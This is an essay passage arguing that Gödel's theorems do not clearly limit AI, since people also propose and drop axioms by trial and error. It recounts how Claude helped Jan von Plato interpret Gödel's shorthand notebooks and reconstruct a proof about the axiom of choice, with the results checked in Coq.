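People also make mistakes and disagree about axioms. In the late 1960s the logician William Reinhardt proposed an axiom for an even larger kind of infinity, and in 1971 Kenneth Kunen proved that it contradicts the axiom of choice. The set theorist Hugh Woodin argued around 2000 that the continuum hypothesis is false, and has since worked on an axiom that would make it true. This looks more like trial and error than infallible insight. A program can also propose an axiom, work out its consequences and drop it if it leads to a contradiction.

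A language model isn't confined to the theorems of one formal system, because it can write down a new axiom as easily as any other sentence. This counts against a suggestion in an Indian Express editorial that Gödel's theorems may limit AI because language models rely on probability and statistics, which are formal systems. The difficulty is having good reasons to accept the new axiom. The Riemann proof doesn't show whether AI can do this, because it needed only Lean's three standard axioms.

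AI has helped with research on Gödel's own work on axioms. Since 2017 Jan von Plato of the University of Helsinki has led a project on 16 workbooks that Gödel filled in the early 1940s, much of them in an obsolete German shorthand. His group had been working out the mathematics at about a page a week. In September 2026 von Plato gave Claude his transcriptions and six of his books about Gödel. Within days Claude produced a 650-page explanation, which he checked page by page. UA.News' *AI finds hundreds of unknown theorems in Gödel's notes* reports that Claude identified 663 theorems for which Gödel had a proof, a sketch or an idea. In tests with Coq, another proof checker, about 400 were correct as written, about 200 needed clearer wording or extra assumptions, and about 50 were false. Gödel had marked some of the false ones himself, according to UA.News' *AI has deciphered 1,000 pages of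 mathematician Kurt Gödel's notes* (2026).

Claude also reconstructed a proof that the axiom of choice is independent of the other axioms of set theory. Paul Cohen became famous for completing the proof of this in 1963, and Gödel later said he had proved it in the 1940s but could not recover the argument from his notes. Von Plato found a mistake in one of Gödel's definitions, which Gödel had written down correctly two years earlier. The reconstruction passed a check in Coq. Joel David Hamkins, who had not seen it, said it would be an outstanding result if confirmed, but that historians would have to work out how much of it is Gödel's and how much is Claude's.

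Reconstructing a proof about an axiom is different from deciding whether to adopt one. A better test would be to ask AI systems for new axioms and see whether set theorists came to accept them for the same kinds of reasons they accepted projective determinacy. That could take decades, and success wouldn't show that machines can match every axiom people might ever choose. But the axioms people have chosen so far aren't evidence for Gödel's view either, because a very short program could print them all.
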